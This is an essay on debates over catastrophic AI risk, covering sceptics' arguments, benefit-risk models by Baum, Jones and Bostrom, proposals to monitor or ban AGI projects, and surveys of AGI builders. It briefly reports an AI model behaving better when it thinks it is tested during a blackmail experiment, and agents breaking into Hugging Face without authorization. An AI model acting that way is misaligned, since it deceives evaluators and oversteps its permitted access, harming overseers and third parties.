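Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case against expecting a catastrophe in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy slowly. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and working routines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to adopt AI at a similar pace, especially where mistakes can kill people. They think this would leave time to notice and fix problems.

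The essay also distinguishes intelligence from power. A brilliant system can do great harm only if it gets access to money, machines or networks, and people can limit that access. Engineers already know how to restrict what a program can reach, record what it does and shut it down, even if they have not solved alignment. The essay also questions stories in which an AI destroys the world by taking a simple goal too literally. A system with such poor judgment would botch small jobs first, and nobody would then trust it with large ones.

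The main reply to the first argument is that some dangerous uses can begin before hospitals and banks adopt AI. A developer can use a new model in its own AI research almost as soon as training ends. As for small failures, a model might behave better when it thinks people are testing it, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

Events in 2026 supported both sides. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet without authorization, many of them broke into the AI company Hugging Face without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the number of attacking agents at 700. The incident makes it harder to assume that developers will apply ordinary security measures well. However, nothing close to a catastrophe followed. The survey in which nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on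 their firms also fits the prediction of slow adoption.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, because he thinks they lack the understanding of the physical world that planning requires. He also thinks a desire to dominate comes from evolution, so an intelligent machine would not have one unless someone built it in. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the risk as below 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, gives 99.9%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models and stresses that they fail unpredictably on problems unlike those in their training data.

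The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened the claim that such models can only recombine what they have read. They provide much less evidence about whether a model can run a business or plan in the physical world, where the sceptics may still be right. If AGI does require a new kind of system, that could delay the danger without removing it. An AI might also take resources without any desire to dominate, as in Omohundro's chess example.

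The AI Now Institute, a research organization in New York, argues in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that talk of AGI helps companies attract money and avoid scrutiny, and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Many researchers also worry more about nearer problems. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% of respondents rated the use of AI to spread false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher with a different main concern could still consistently give extinction a 10% chance. AI Now's argument is a good reason to ask who benefits from warnings about AGI, but those warnings could still be true.

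Researchers do not agree on what to do either. In December 2024, 34% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey preferred faster AI progress over the next five years, 29% preferred the current pace, and 34% preferred slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a different survey, in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The two samples may differ too much to show that researchers changed their minds.

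### What AGI might be good for

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. It could also help governments avoid wars and defend people against new bioweapons. Economists add the prospect of faster growth. An economy growing by 10% a year doubles in about seven years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

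So far, the strongest evidence of benefit comes from mathematics, where outsiders can check the work. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Anyone can rerun those checks, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so they remain the company's claims until others have examined them.

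Medical claims take much longer to test because promising molecules have to go through clinical trials, and most of them fail. Partly for this reason, even Bostrom does not expect AI systems just short of AGI to reduce death rates quickly. Nobody has yet shown that AI can reverse human aging or protect people from future wars or pandemics, so the benefits that could justify the largest risks have the least evidence.

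### Weighing the benefits against the risk

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) considers technologies that could greatly improve human life if they work and end civilization if they fail. Baum compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, which most people would refuse but someone sick and penniless might consider. Society faced a similar choice in 1945, when some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after concluding from well-tested physics that the chance was extremely small, but AGI developers have no equally well-tested theory for estimating their risk.

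Baum uses invented odds to show what a decision about launching AGI would involve. Suppose AGI had a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population with no loss in quality of life. The expected population would be the same as without AGI. If the chance of the good outcome were 51%, the expected population would be higher with AGI, but many people would still refuse to launch it, because they don't think extra lives in one outcome can make up for everyone's death in the other. In another example, AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If a successful AGI removed those other threats, launching it would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 50%.

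The second example holds only if there is no better way to reduce the other threats. Baum suggests cutting greenhouse gas emissions and improving conditions for the world's poor, partly because people who are less desperate have less reason to gamble on AGI.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models how long society should use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Because the growth rate is ten times the annual risk, another year of use is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts that ratio at about six in the United States today.

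The ratio rises as people grow richer, and how fast it rises depends on how much they value extra wealth. Under logarithmic utility, a 10% raise is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. The ratio then rises by 0.1 a year and takes 40 years to go from six to ten. By then consumption is 55 times higher, and there is a 33% chance that everyone has died. If extra wealth loses its value faster, with a risk-aversion parameter of 2 instead of 1, the ratio reaches ten after about four and a half years, and society should accept a total risk of only about 4%.

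With the second attitude to risk, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from six units to seven. A single gamble for unlimited wealth would therefore be better than staying at today's consumption only if the risk of extinction were below one in seven, or about 14%. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also makes them live longer. If it doubled everyone's remaining years, and people valued each year equally, the cut-off would be 50%.

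In the basic model, the annual risk is fixed, so waiting for better safety research has no benefit. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's paper by letting such research lower the risk over time. He later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version a pause is optimal for some settings.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If it raised the average only to 60 remaining years, the cut-off would fall to 33%.

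Judging by life expectancy can give strange results at these extremes. With a 96% risk, the average is 56 years, which is better than 40, but almost certainly nobody survives. Bostrom's more complicated models account for people who value the near future more or dislike gambles, and they include the option of delaying the launch while safety improves. They generally support more caution than the simple model.

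Suppose the risk from launching AGI today is 20%, and 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. If a year of safety research cuts the risk to 15%, a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch rises from 80% to about 83%. If a second year cuts the risk only to 14%, that chance falls to about 82%, so waiting one year is better than waiting two. These numbers are invented, but Bostrom's models work in much the same way. In his models, the best delay is longer when safety research makes steady progress, and shorter when most of the progress comes quickly or there is almost none.

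Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the actual system. In his models, the best choice under many settings is therefore to reach AGI quickly and pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. This would require someone to be able to pause even with competitors close behind. Safety tests would help only if their results could change the decision, and the tests he models usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

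The main disagreement is over whose lives to count. Like Bostrom's patient, everyone alive today will die without the operation, but humanity can continue through later generations. His paper considers only existing people. He acknowledges in the forum version that a full judgment must include other factors, and in 2003 he showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count. Even among existing people, an 80-year-old has more reason to hurry than a 20-year-old. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom, finds the paper's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. I think the case fails for anyone who cares greatly about future generations, because extinction would prevent them from ever existing, while a delay would do them little harm.

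### Could narrower AI bring most of the benefit?

These models compare AGI with a world that has few other sources of similar benefits, but narrow AI has already produced major scientific results. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, demonstrated its accuracy in a blind competition in 2020, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold cannot run a company or plan a war, and Baum did not expect narrow AI to take over the world, because that would require ability in many domains.

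If narrow AI can deliver much of the benefit, AGI has less to add, and the acceptable risk falls. Suppose people could expect 120 more years of life with AGI and 40 without it. Under Bostrom's formula, any risk below 67% would be acceptable. If narrow medical AI could already give them 80 years, the cut-off would be 33%. Bostrom accepts the general point, and thinks it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years if effective anti-aging treatments were on the way without AGI, since most people alive now could expect to survive the delay.

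The objection is weaker where the work crosses many fields. A system that proposes a drug, designs the trial, interprets the results and persuades a regulator is not very narrow. Narrow tools can also be dangerous, for instance if they help someone design a pathogen, and the chips and methods behind them can bring AGI closer. AlphaFold is good evidence that some benefits do not require AGI, but it does not show how many. It would make sense to find that out before accepting a large risk to get the benefits that do require it.

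Developers can change the odds by choosing a narrower system, and people on both sides of the debate think there are other ways. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limiting what AI can access. Bostrom's waiting times depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, predicts that everyone will die if developers build superhuman AI with present methods. The probability of a catastrophe therefore depends on which methods developers use, what access they give their systems, and whether they stop when a test goes badly.

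## Why would knowing who builds AGI, and how, improve the outcome?

Supporters of monitoring think that if the right people knew more about AGI projects, they could steer those projects away from catastrophe. This argument has five premises:

1. Whether AGI turns out well depends on its builders' goals and on how they design it.
2. Builders settle these things before AGI exists, and it is hard to change them afterwards.
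3. The people who could influence the builders don't know enough about them.
4. If they knew more, they would make better decisions.
5. They have the power to carry out those decisions.

### Testing the premises

AGI builders can have very different goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis, who suggested it might be worth creating morally superior machines even if they eliminated humanity. Yampolskiy, by contrast, thinks people should build AGI only as an expendable tool. How they build AGI matters too. In the experiment with insecure code, giving the training examples a legitimate purpose was enough to prevent the model's harmful behavior.

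But competition could matter more than any one builder's goals or design. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several projects race to launch AGI first. In the model, the risk is higher when there are more projects, each strongly prefers its own AGI to a rival's, and they are about equally capable, because cutting corners on safety is then more likely to decide who wins. If the race pushes every builder into the same shortcuts, knowing the number of projects and how close they are in capability may be more useful than knowing what each builder wants.

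David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a difficulty with the timing of these choices. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. This is only partly true of AI, since developers retrain and update their models all the time. But some steps are much harder to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights or losing control of a system that resists correction. Information has to arrive before those steps, which may come after the original design choice.

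Governments have lacked facts about AI, or at least been slow to notice them. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) point out that facial recognition and convincing fake videos took governments by surprise, although researchers had been working on the underlying technologies for well over a decade. The information was public, but too few officials were following it. Facts about today's leading models are harder to get. In 2020, OpenAI published details of how it had designed and trained GPT-3, but developers now disclose very little of this kind, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

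It is less clear that better-informed people would make better decisions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) describes a METR estimate, published in November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. A day later, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. The timing alone can't show that the estimate prompted his post, and even if it did, people who accept the estimate can disagree about whether a ban is wise. Facts about rivals' progress could also make a race worse. But governments will probably make some decisions with or without good information, and Whittlestone and Clark predicted that those without it would be surprised by new systems and pass hurried, imprecise laws.

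Information can sometimes change a builder's behavior even when no law compels it. In 2018, the Gender Shades project tested commercial facial recognition systems and found that their performance varied with people's gender and skin type. IBM, one of the companies tested, updated its system to reduce the bias. But that update improved IBM's product, whereas a company that delays AGI could lose its lead. The argument for monitoring is probably weakest on whether anyone would have the power to act on what it reveals. Governments can force a company to act, but they have little authority over projects abroad, and IFP thinks the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with automated AI research or coordinate a response.

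### What each fact is for

Each of the seven attributes in GCRI's surveys can help with a particular decision.

| Attribute | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|
| Country | Which states a treaty would need to include |
| Type of institution | Whether to work through a company regulator, a university review board or a government department |
| Military connections | Whether defense ministries need to take part in negotiations |
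| Open-source code | Whether it is enough to deal with the developer, or whether others can already copy the work |
| Stated goals | Which projects might agree to cooperate |
| Engagement with safety | Whom to persuade, and whom to ask for help |
| Size | Which projects to examine first |

Facts about a project are more useful in combination. Suppose a survey finds a university laboratory in Canada that has a grant from a military research agency, publishes its code and dismisses concerns about safety. A regulator of companies could do little about it, but the university's review board could restrict the work, and the agency could attach safety conditions to its next grant. Both would need to act before the laboratory published anything dangerous.

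Some facts about AGI projects can't guide decisions until people agree on what those facts imply. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite Goertzel, who prefers open-source projects because large corporations tend to concentrate wealth and influence government policy in their own favor. They also cite Bostrom, who thinks open-source AGI could be more dangerous because giving everyone the same code would make the race to build it closer. Goertzel and Bostrom could read the same list of open-source projects and draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

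### How much is the information worth?

Information is valuable only if it leads to a better decision. Its value is how much it lowers the expected loss from the best available choice.

In an example with invented numbers, a project has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If it is unsafe and nobody intervenes, it causes a disaster with a loss of 100 units. Intervening causes a loss of 5 units and always prevents the disaster.

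| What the authorities know | Best policy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the chance is 10% | Always intervene | 5 |
| For certain, whether the project is unsafe | Intervene only if it is unsafe | 0.5 |
| What an imperfect monitor reports | Intervene only if the monitor flags the project | 3.8 |
| Anything, but nobody can intervene | None | 10 |

Doing nothing would cost 10 units on average, so authorities with no further information should always intervene, at a cost of 5. With perfect information, they would need to intervene only one time in ten, at an average cost of 0.5. They should therefore be willing to pay up to 4.5 units for that information.

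The imperfect monitor catches 70% of unsafe projects and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 100 are unsafe, and the monitor catches 70 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 safe projects. The authorities therefore intervene 160 times, for a total loss of 800 units, and the 30 unsafe projects that the monitor missed add another 3,000. The average loss is 3.8 units per project, compared with 5 if the authorities intervened in every project, so the monitor is worth up to 1.2 units per project.

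A slightly worse monitor could be useless. If it caught only half of the unsafe projects, the average loss would be 5.7, and the authorities would do better to ignore it and intervene every time. With these numbers, the monitor has to catch more than about 57% of unsafe projects to be useful.

Information can be worth more when intervening is expensive. If intervening cost 20 units instead of 5, the authorities' best choice without information would change from intervening in every project to doing nothing, which would cost 10 units on average. The original monitor would reduce this average to 6.2, so it would be worth 3.8 units.

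If nobody can intervene, the average loss is 10 regardless of what anyone knows, so even perfect information is worthless. Information is also worthless if it arrives too late or goes to people who would ignore it.

The example also assumes that monitoring doesn't change how builders behave. But a careless builder who expects an inspection might become more careful, which would make monitoring more valuable. A builder might also hide dangerous work, in which case the monitor would catch a smaller share of unsafe projects.

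### From surveillance to public measurement

The early proposals focused on secret projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues report that Hughes in 2007, Shulman in 2009 and Dewey in 2015 all proposed global surveillance to find rogue AGI projects. Hughes saw regulation as an alternative to Joy's proposal to give up the technology. Shulman worried that countries would compete to build AGI for economic and military dominance. In 2012, Goertzel suggested that a limited AGI could do this surveillance, though someone would first have to build one that people could trust.

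GCRI began by surveying public sources. When Baum announced the first survey in 2017, he wrote that research on AGI risk had been "largely disconnected from the actual state of affairs" in AGI development. He described the survey's contents as what people needed to know to make a difference. Such a survey requires no new powers or treaty, but it is unlikely to find the secret projects that worried Hughes, Shulman and Dewey.

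Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, proposed that governments measure AI development themselves. Governments would test deployed AI systems for bias, reliability and possible misuse, follow research by counting papers and tracking test results, and monitor who controlled the talent, data and computing power. Repeating these measurements would reveal trends. For example, if AI for attacking computer networks was improving faster than AI for defending them, a government could put more money into defense. Heavy use of computing power could be an early sign of which companies were likely to build the most capable systems.

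They thought the main way this could fail was for a government to set up a measurement office unconnected to actual decisions. So they recommended starting with small projects, each tied to a policy problem that some department already needed to solve.

However, they did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' internal information. For commercial systems, a government would see only what an ordinary customer could. In 2021 that may have been enough for many purposes, but companies now use some of the most capable models internally before any customer can. Officials with only a customer's access would learn about these systems late or not at all.

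### How would anyone know that AGI was near?

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) examines when a government could build AGI quickly by spending enough money. At this stage, which the paper calls the "runway", researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, and the remaining engineering problems can be divided among many teams working at once. Before then, more money does little good. In 1932, the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had an atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists did not yet know how to divide up the work, as they did by 1942.

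Levin and Maas suggest six signs that AGI has reached this stage:

- Researchers have divided the problem into well-defined parts.
- They can estimate how much performance will improve with more computing, data or training.
- Progress depends more on equipment and software than on rare new ideas.
- There are several promising ways around each likely obstacle.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Companies or governments suddenly change their behavior, for example by seeking far more money.

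Levin and Maas hoped that measuring signs that AGI was near could provide a "fire alarm", giving people time to take precautions. But they also expected the alarm to be dangerous, because once governments believed they could reach AGI within a few years, each would have a reason to start before its rivals. They still thought open measurement was better than leaving governments to guess in private.

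The funding sign that Levin and Maas proposed has become much stronger since 2020. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4% of US national income, which Levin and Maas equated to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. They thought private companies could not afford a comparable AGI project. No AI laboratory had then secured even several billion dollars a year, which they took as evidence against being on the runway. The sponsors of a bill to ban superintelligence now complain that AI companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Some of this money pays for serving customers, so it doesn't prove that AGI is close. But monitoring only large government projects would have missed the largest change since 2020.

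### The Institute for Progress proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to "pace" automated AI development. IFP responded in August with 23 recommendations. It found the evidence for rapid automation fairly good, but was much less sure how much automation would speed up AI progress or how dangerous that would be. It therefore aimed for recommendations that would cost little, or be useful for other reasons, even if the danger turns out to be small.

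IFP proposes that the government work with companies and outside experts to set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, defenses against AI-enabled attacks, or new uses for existing models. Officials would therefore know in advance which decision depended on information about companies' research.

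IFP lists five categories of information that outsiders need:

- general AI capabilities and what drives their improvement
- how well AI performs the tasks involved in AI research
- how far each company has automated its own research, including how often people review the AI's work
- how companies manage the risks, and what has gone wrong
- the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave

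It recommends legal disclosure requirements only for the last two categories, along with protection for whistleblowers. For the first three, it relies on companies to publish voluntarily, and some already publish a little. In September, OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. The company promised to remain open about its progress while protecting security and proprietary information.

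Under voluntary disclosure, a company about to cross a threshold would have a strong reason to stop publishing the figures that would show it was getting close. Those figures are mostly in the first three categories. As part of its answer, IFP proposes placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, inside the companies. It wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. Officials could then see things that the public could not, but only if the companies or Congress let them in.

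In *Import AI 468*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) welcomed the recommendations because they would give governments more options as powerful systems are developed. He works for Anthropic, which would have to follow any resulting rules, so his support suggests that at least some people in the industry find the recommendations tolerable. It is weaker evidence of whether they are strict enough.

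### Should governments ban superintelligence instead?

If the possible disaster is bad enough, even a good monitor may miss too many unsafe projects, and intervening in every project may be better. This is roughly the argument for a ban. Suppose the disaster in the earlier example causes a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100. The average loss with the monitor rises to 30.8, almost all of it from the unsafe projects it misses, while the average loss from intervening in every project is still 5. The monitor would have to catch about 96% of unsafe projects to do better.

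In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and others called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes their two conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

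Supporters of stricter limits also doubt that anyone can monitor development well enough. Common Dreams cites Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model might pose later. Approving models one at a time could then lead to "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval. In terms of the example, they are saying that the monitor's catch rate is too low, and perhaps unknown.

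Opponents reply that a ban would mean losing far more than 5 units. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) argues that it would give up medical advances and economic growth over risks that are still speculative, while China carried on. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejects a ban, though he wants legal limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. If the loss from intervening were 50 units instead of 5, and the loss from the disaster were still 1,000, the original monitor would be better than a ban, with an average loss of 38 against 50. The choice therefore depends on how much a ban would sacrifice and how bad the disaster would be.

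It is also hard to define what to ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of their bill, included AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The version they introduced covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, as well as any system with one of six traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the capacity to automate AI research. *Reason* points out that the sponsors have said existing models can do this, so the bill might outlaw models people already use.

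A ban would still require monitoring. Someone would have to find the projects, test their models and decide whether the ban applied to them. Sanders and Casar's early summary assigns the new agency to monitor frontier AI "at all stages of the lifecycle". They disagree with IFP mostly about what the government should do with the information and whether it should let development continue while collecting it.

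### Does oversight slow down a useful technology?

Other critics think that even modest oversight will do more harm than good. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Adam Thierer argued that the United States had succeeded in digital technology while Europe had crippled its industry with too much regulation. He warned that "fear-based" rules from Europe and the American states now threatened that success. *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), from the Center for Data Innovation, similarly argues that differing state laws will hold back US companies in a race with China.

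Reporting takes staff time and can expose trade secrets. Officials might also later turn a duty to report into a duty to ask permission. IFP shares some of this concern, since one of its criteria is to avoid creating a regulatory system that others could easily misuse. But these drawbacks vary greatly with the kind of oversight. A company can keep developing its model while it reports an accident, but not while it waits for a license. A single national standard could solve the problem of differing state laws without giving up disclosure.

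Good information can also reduce interference. In the original example, authorities who know nothing intervene in all 1,000 projects, while those with the imperfect monitor leave 840 alone. The critics still have a point about the other 160, because 90 are safe. A monitor with fewer false alarms would be better for both the industry and the regulator. ITIF, which opposes the ban, wants Congress to strengthen safety research and testing, so some critics of heavy regulation already accept part of the case for monitoring.

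Limiting the duties to the largest projects would spare small firms most of the expense, but it would also exempt any small project that found a cheaper way to build AGI.

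## Who is building AGI?

In 2020, GCRI counted 72 projects trying to build AGI, and about three-quarters of them had roughly 15 or fewer full-time staff. The most capable AI of 2026 comes from a few very large companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers on safety, and only three of them had a project on GCRI's list. The difference comes partly from six years of growth and partly from how GCRI decided what to count.

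### How GCRI counted projects

GCRI used only public information for its 2017 and 2020 surveys. Its researchers read the field's journal and conference papers, looked through projects' websites and searched the web. For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They searched in English, so they probably missed some projects that publish only in other languages.

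A project counted as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, even an update to its website. The activity did not have to show technical progress, because a project might keep its research private. Under this rule, a project that closed in 2019 still counted as active in 2020.

GCRI then classified each project by institution, open-source code, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. Anyone can check that a university is in California, but several of the other classifications depend on rules that GCRI could reasonably have set differently:

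- Any military connection counted, however small. ACT-R, a model of human thinking at Carnegie Mellon University, qualified because it had received money from a US Navy research office, among other ties.
- A project's code counted as open if the project had published any of its AGI code.
- Only explicit statements by a project or its team counted as goals.
- A project was "active" on safety if it had dedicated safety work, "moderate" if it only acknowledged the issue, and "dismissive" if it argued that the concerns were mistaken.
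- Size ran from small, with about five or fewer full-time staff, to large, with about 50 or more.

### What the surveys found

Baum found 45 AGI projects in 30 countries in 2017, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 in 37 countries in 2020. Most of the increase came from better searching. With their new methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 25 more projects that had been active in 2017, bringing that year's total to 70. Over the next three years, 13 of these projects became inactive and 15 new ones appeared. With the old methods alone, the 2020 survey would have found 46 projects, one more than Baum did.

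Six of the projects that Baum missed had no public presence in 2017, so no search could have found them. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that about six others may have had no public presence in 2020. The total of 37 countries includes 14 that had only partner organizations. The 72 projects had their headquarters in the other 23. The Human Brain Project, a European research consortium, alone was present in 19 countries.

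Some projects in this table had more than one type of institution or goal.

| Attribute | 2017 recount (70 projects) | 2020 (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Private corporation | 32 | 39 |
| Academic institution | 21 | 15 |
| Publicly traded corporation | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 3 |
| Open-source code | 32 | 33 |
| Known military connections | 10 | 9 |
| Goal of benefiting humanity | 33 | 38 |
| Goal of advancing knowledge | 28 | 26 |
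| Active on safety | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate on safety | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive of safety concerns | 4 | 4 |
| No known position on safety | 39 | 38 |

Only a quarter of the 2020 projects had dedicated safety work, which GCRI labeled "active". GCRI found no public position on safety for more than half, though some of these may have worked on safety without publishing about it. The "active" projects also differed widely in their attitudes to safety. AERA, a project in Iceland, received that label because its researchers had written about safety during self-improvement, but they argued that certain design principles would make safety easy to achieve.

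Fitzgerald and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that academic projects neglect safety more than corporate ones do. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). The gap would have closed if one more of those academic projects had engaged with safety. The difference was somewhat larger between projects with different goals. Of the 20 projects that wanted only to benefit humanity, 11 (55%) engaged with safety, compared with 4 of the 11 (36%) that wanted only to advance knowledge.

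Most of the nine military connections involved funding for basic research. The two main exceptions were Cyc, a project in Texas that had worked on terrorism analysis for US defense agencies, and a company that advertised military applications and was affiliated with the Soar project at the University of Michigan. GCRI saw no sign that any military was pursuing AGI to gain a major strategic advantage, although it acknowledged that such a program would probably be secret. It also saw little rivalry between the United States, which led 32 projects, and China, which led five. American organizations took part in six of the nine projects with a Chinese presence.

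### What the method missed

Today's leading models rely on deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data. GCRI left out deep-learning groups unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could ever lead to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that if it could, the landscape would look "substantially different" from the one they described.

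Under this rule, GCRI excluded Google Brain, a research group at Google, because it worked mainly on narrow AI. But in 2017, researchers from Google Brain and other parts of Google had introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. An observer who wanted early warning of those models would have learned more from Google Brain than from most of the 72 projects on the list.

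GCRI also looked carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon and Apple and found none. Alibaba is now one of the nine developers in the *AI Safety Index*. Another of the nine, the Chinese company Z.ai, existed in 2020 under the name Zhipu but was not on GCRI's list. Four more, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not exist in 2020, so a survey like this needs to be repeated often.

Project size turned out to be a poor guide to capacity. The four largest projects in GCRI's survey were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, a Swiss attempt to simulate a brain. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain in 2024, both without producing AGI. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and OpenAI became two of the world's leading AI developers.

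GCRI collected the data for its 2020 survey between June and September of that year, just after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, and concluded that the field had changed little in three years. This was correct by GCRI's measures. The survey shows that OpenAI now had a for-profit part as well as a nonprofit one, but none of the survey's seven attributes measured what GPT-3 could do.

### The main builders in 2026

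The *AI Safety Index* covers nine leading developers and is not a complete list. This table's information on military connections and safety frameworks comes from the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026. A safety framework is a company's published plan for identifying and managing severe risks from its models. The grades rate each company's overall safety practices from A+ to F.

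| Company | Country | Ownership | Military connections | Safety framework | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Publicly traded | Pentagon contract, later forfeited | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | Private | Pentagon contract | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | Part of a publicly traded company | Pentagon deal for use on classified networks | Yes | C |
| Meta | US | Publicly traded | Models for US and allied defense agencies | Yes | D+ |
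| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | Publicly traded | US allegations, which it disputes | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Part of a publicly traded company | Past work with a state arms maker; other US allegations, which it denies | No | D- |
| xAI | US | Part of a publicly traded company | Pentagon contracts | Yes | F |
| DeepSeek | China | Private | US allegations, to which it has not responded | No | F |
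| Mistral | France | Private | Contracts with three countries' armed forces | No | F |

The table omits size because all nine companies would fall into GCRI's largest category, which begins at about 50 staff. It also omits open weights, which are now more important than open-source code, because a yes or no would hide which models each company releases. All except Anthropic have published the weights of at least some models. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, while OpenAI keeps its best ones closed.

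Most of these companies openly aim to build AGI or something beyond it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Z.ai use the term AGI for their goal. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate aim. Anthropic usually uses the term "powerful AI" instead, and xAI's official mission is to understand the universe. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, has mocked talk of AGI as an attempt to create God. Under GCRI's old rule, Mistral might not count as an AGI project, although it builds models much as its rivals do.

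Three other builders are not in the Index. Microsoft, whose research group was already on GCRI's list in 2020, announced a team to work on superintelligence in 2025. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes open-weight models under the name Kimi. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024, and the company named superintelligence as its only goal and product. Researchers could easily identify such a company from its declared goal, but they would have few published safety practices to grade in an index.

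The nine also include no government projects, but the Index covers only companies, so such projects may still exist. In 2020, GCRI found two projects that belonged entirely to a government. Both were at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and studied the brain.

### From research grants to military customers

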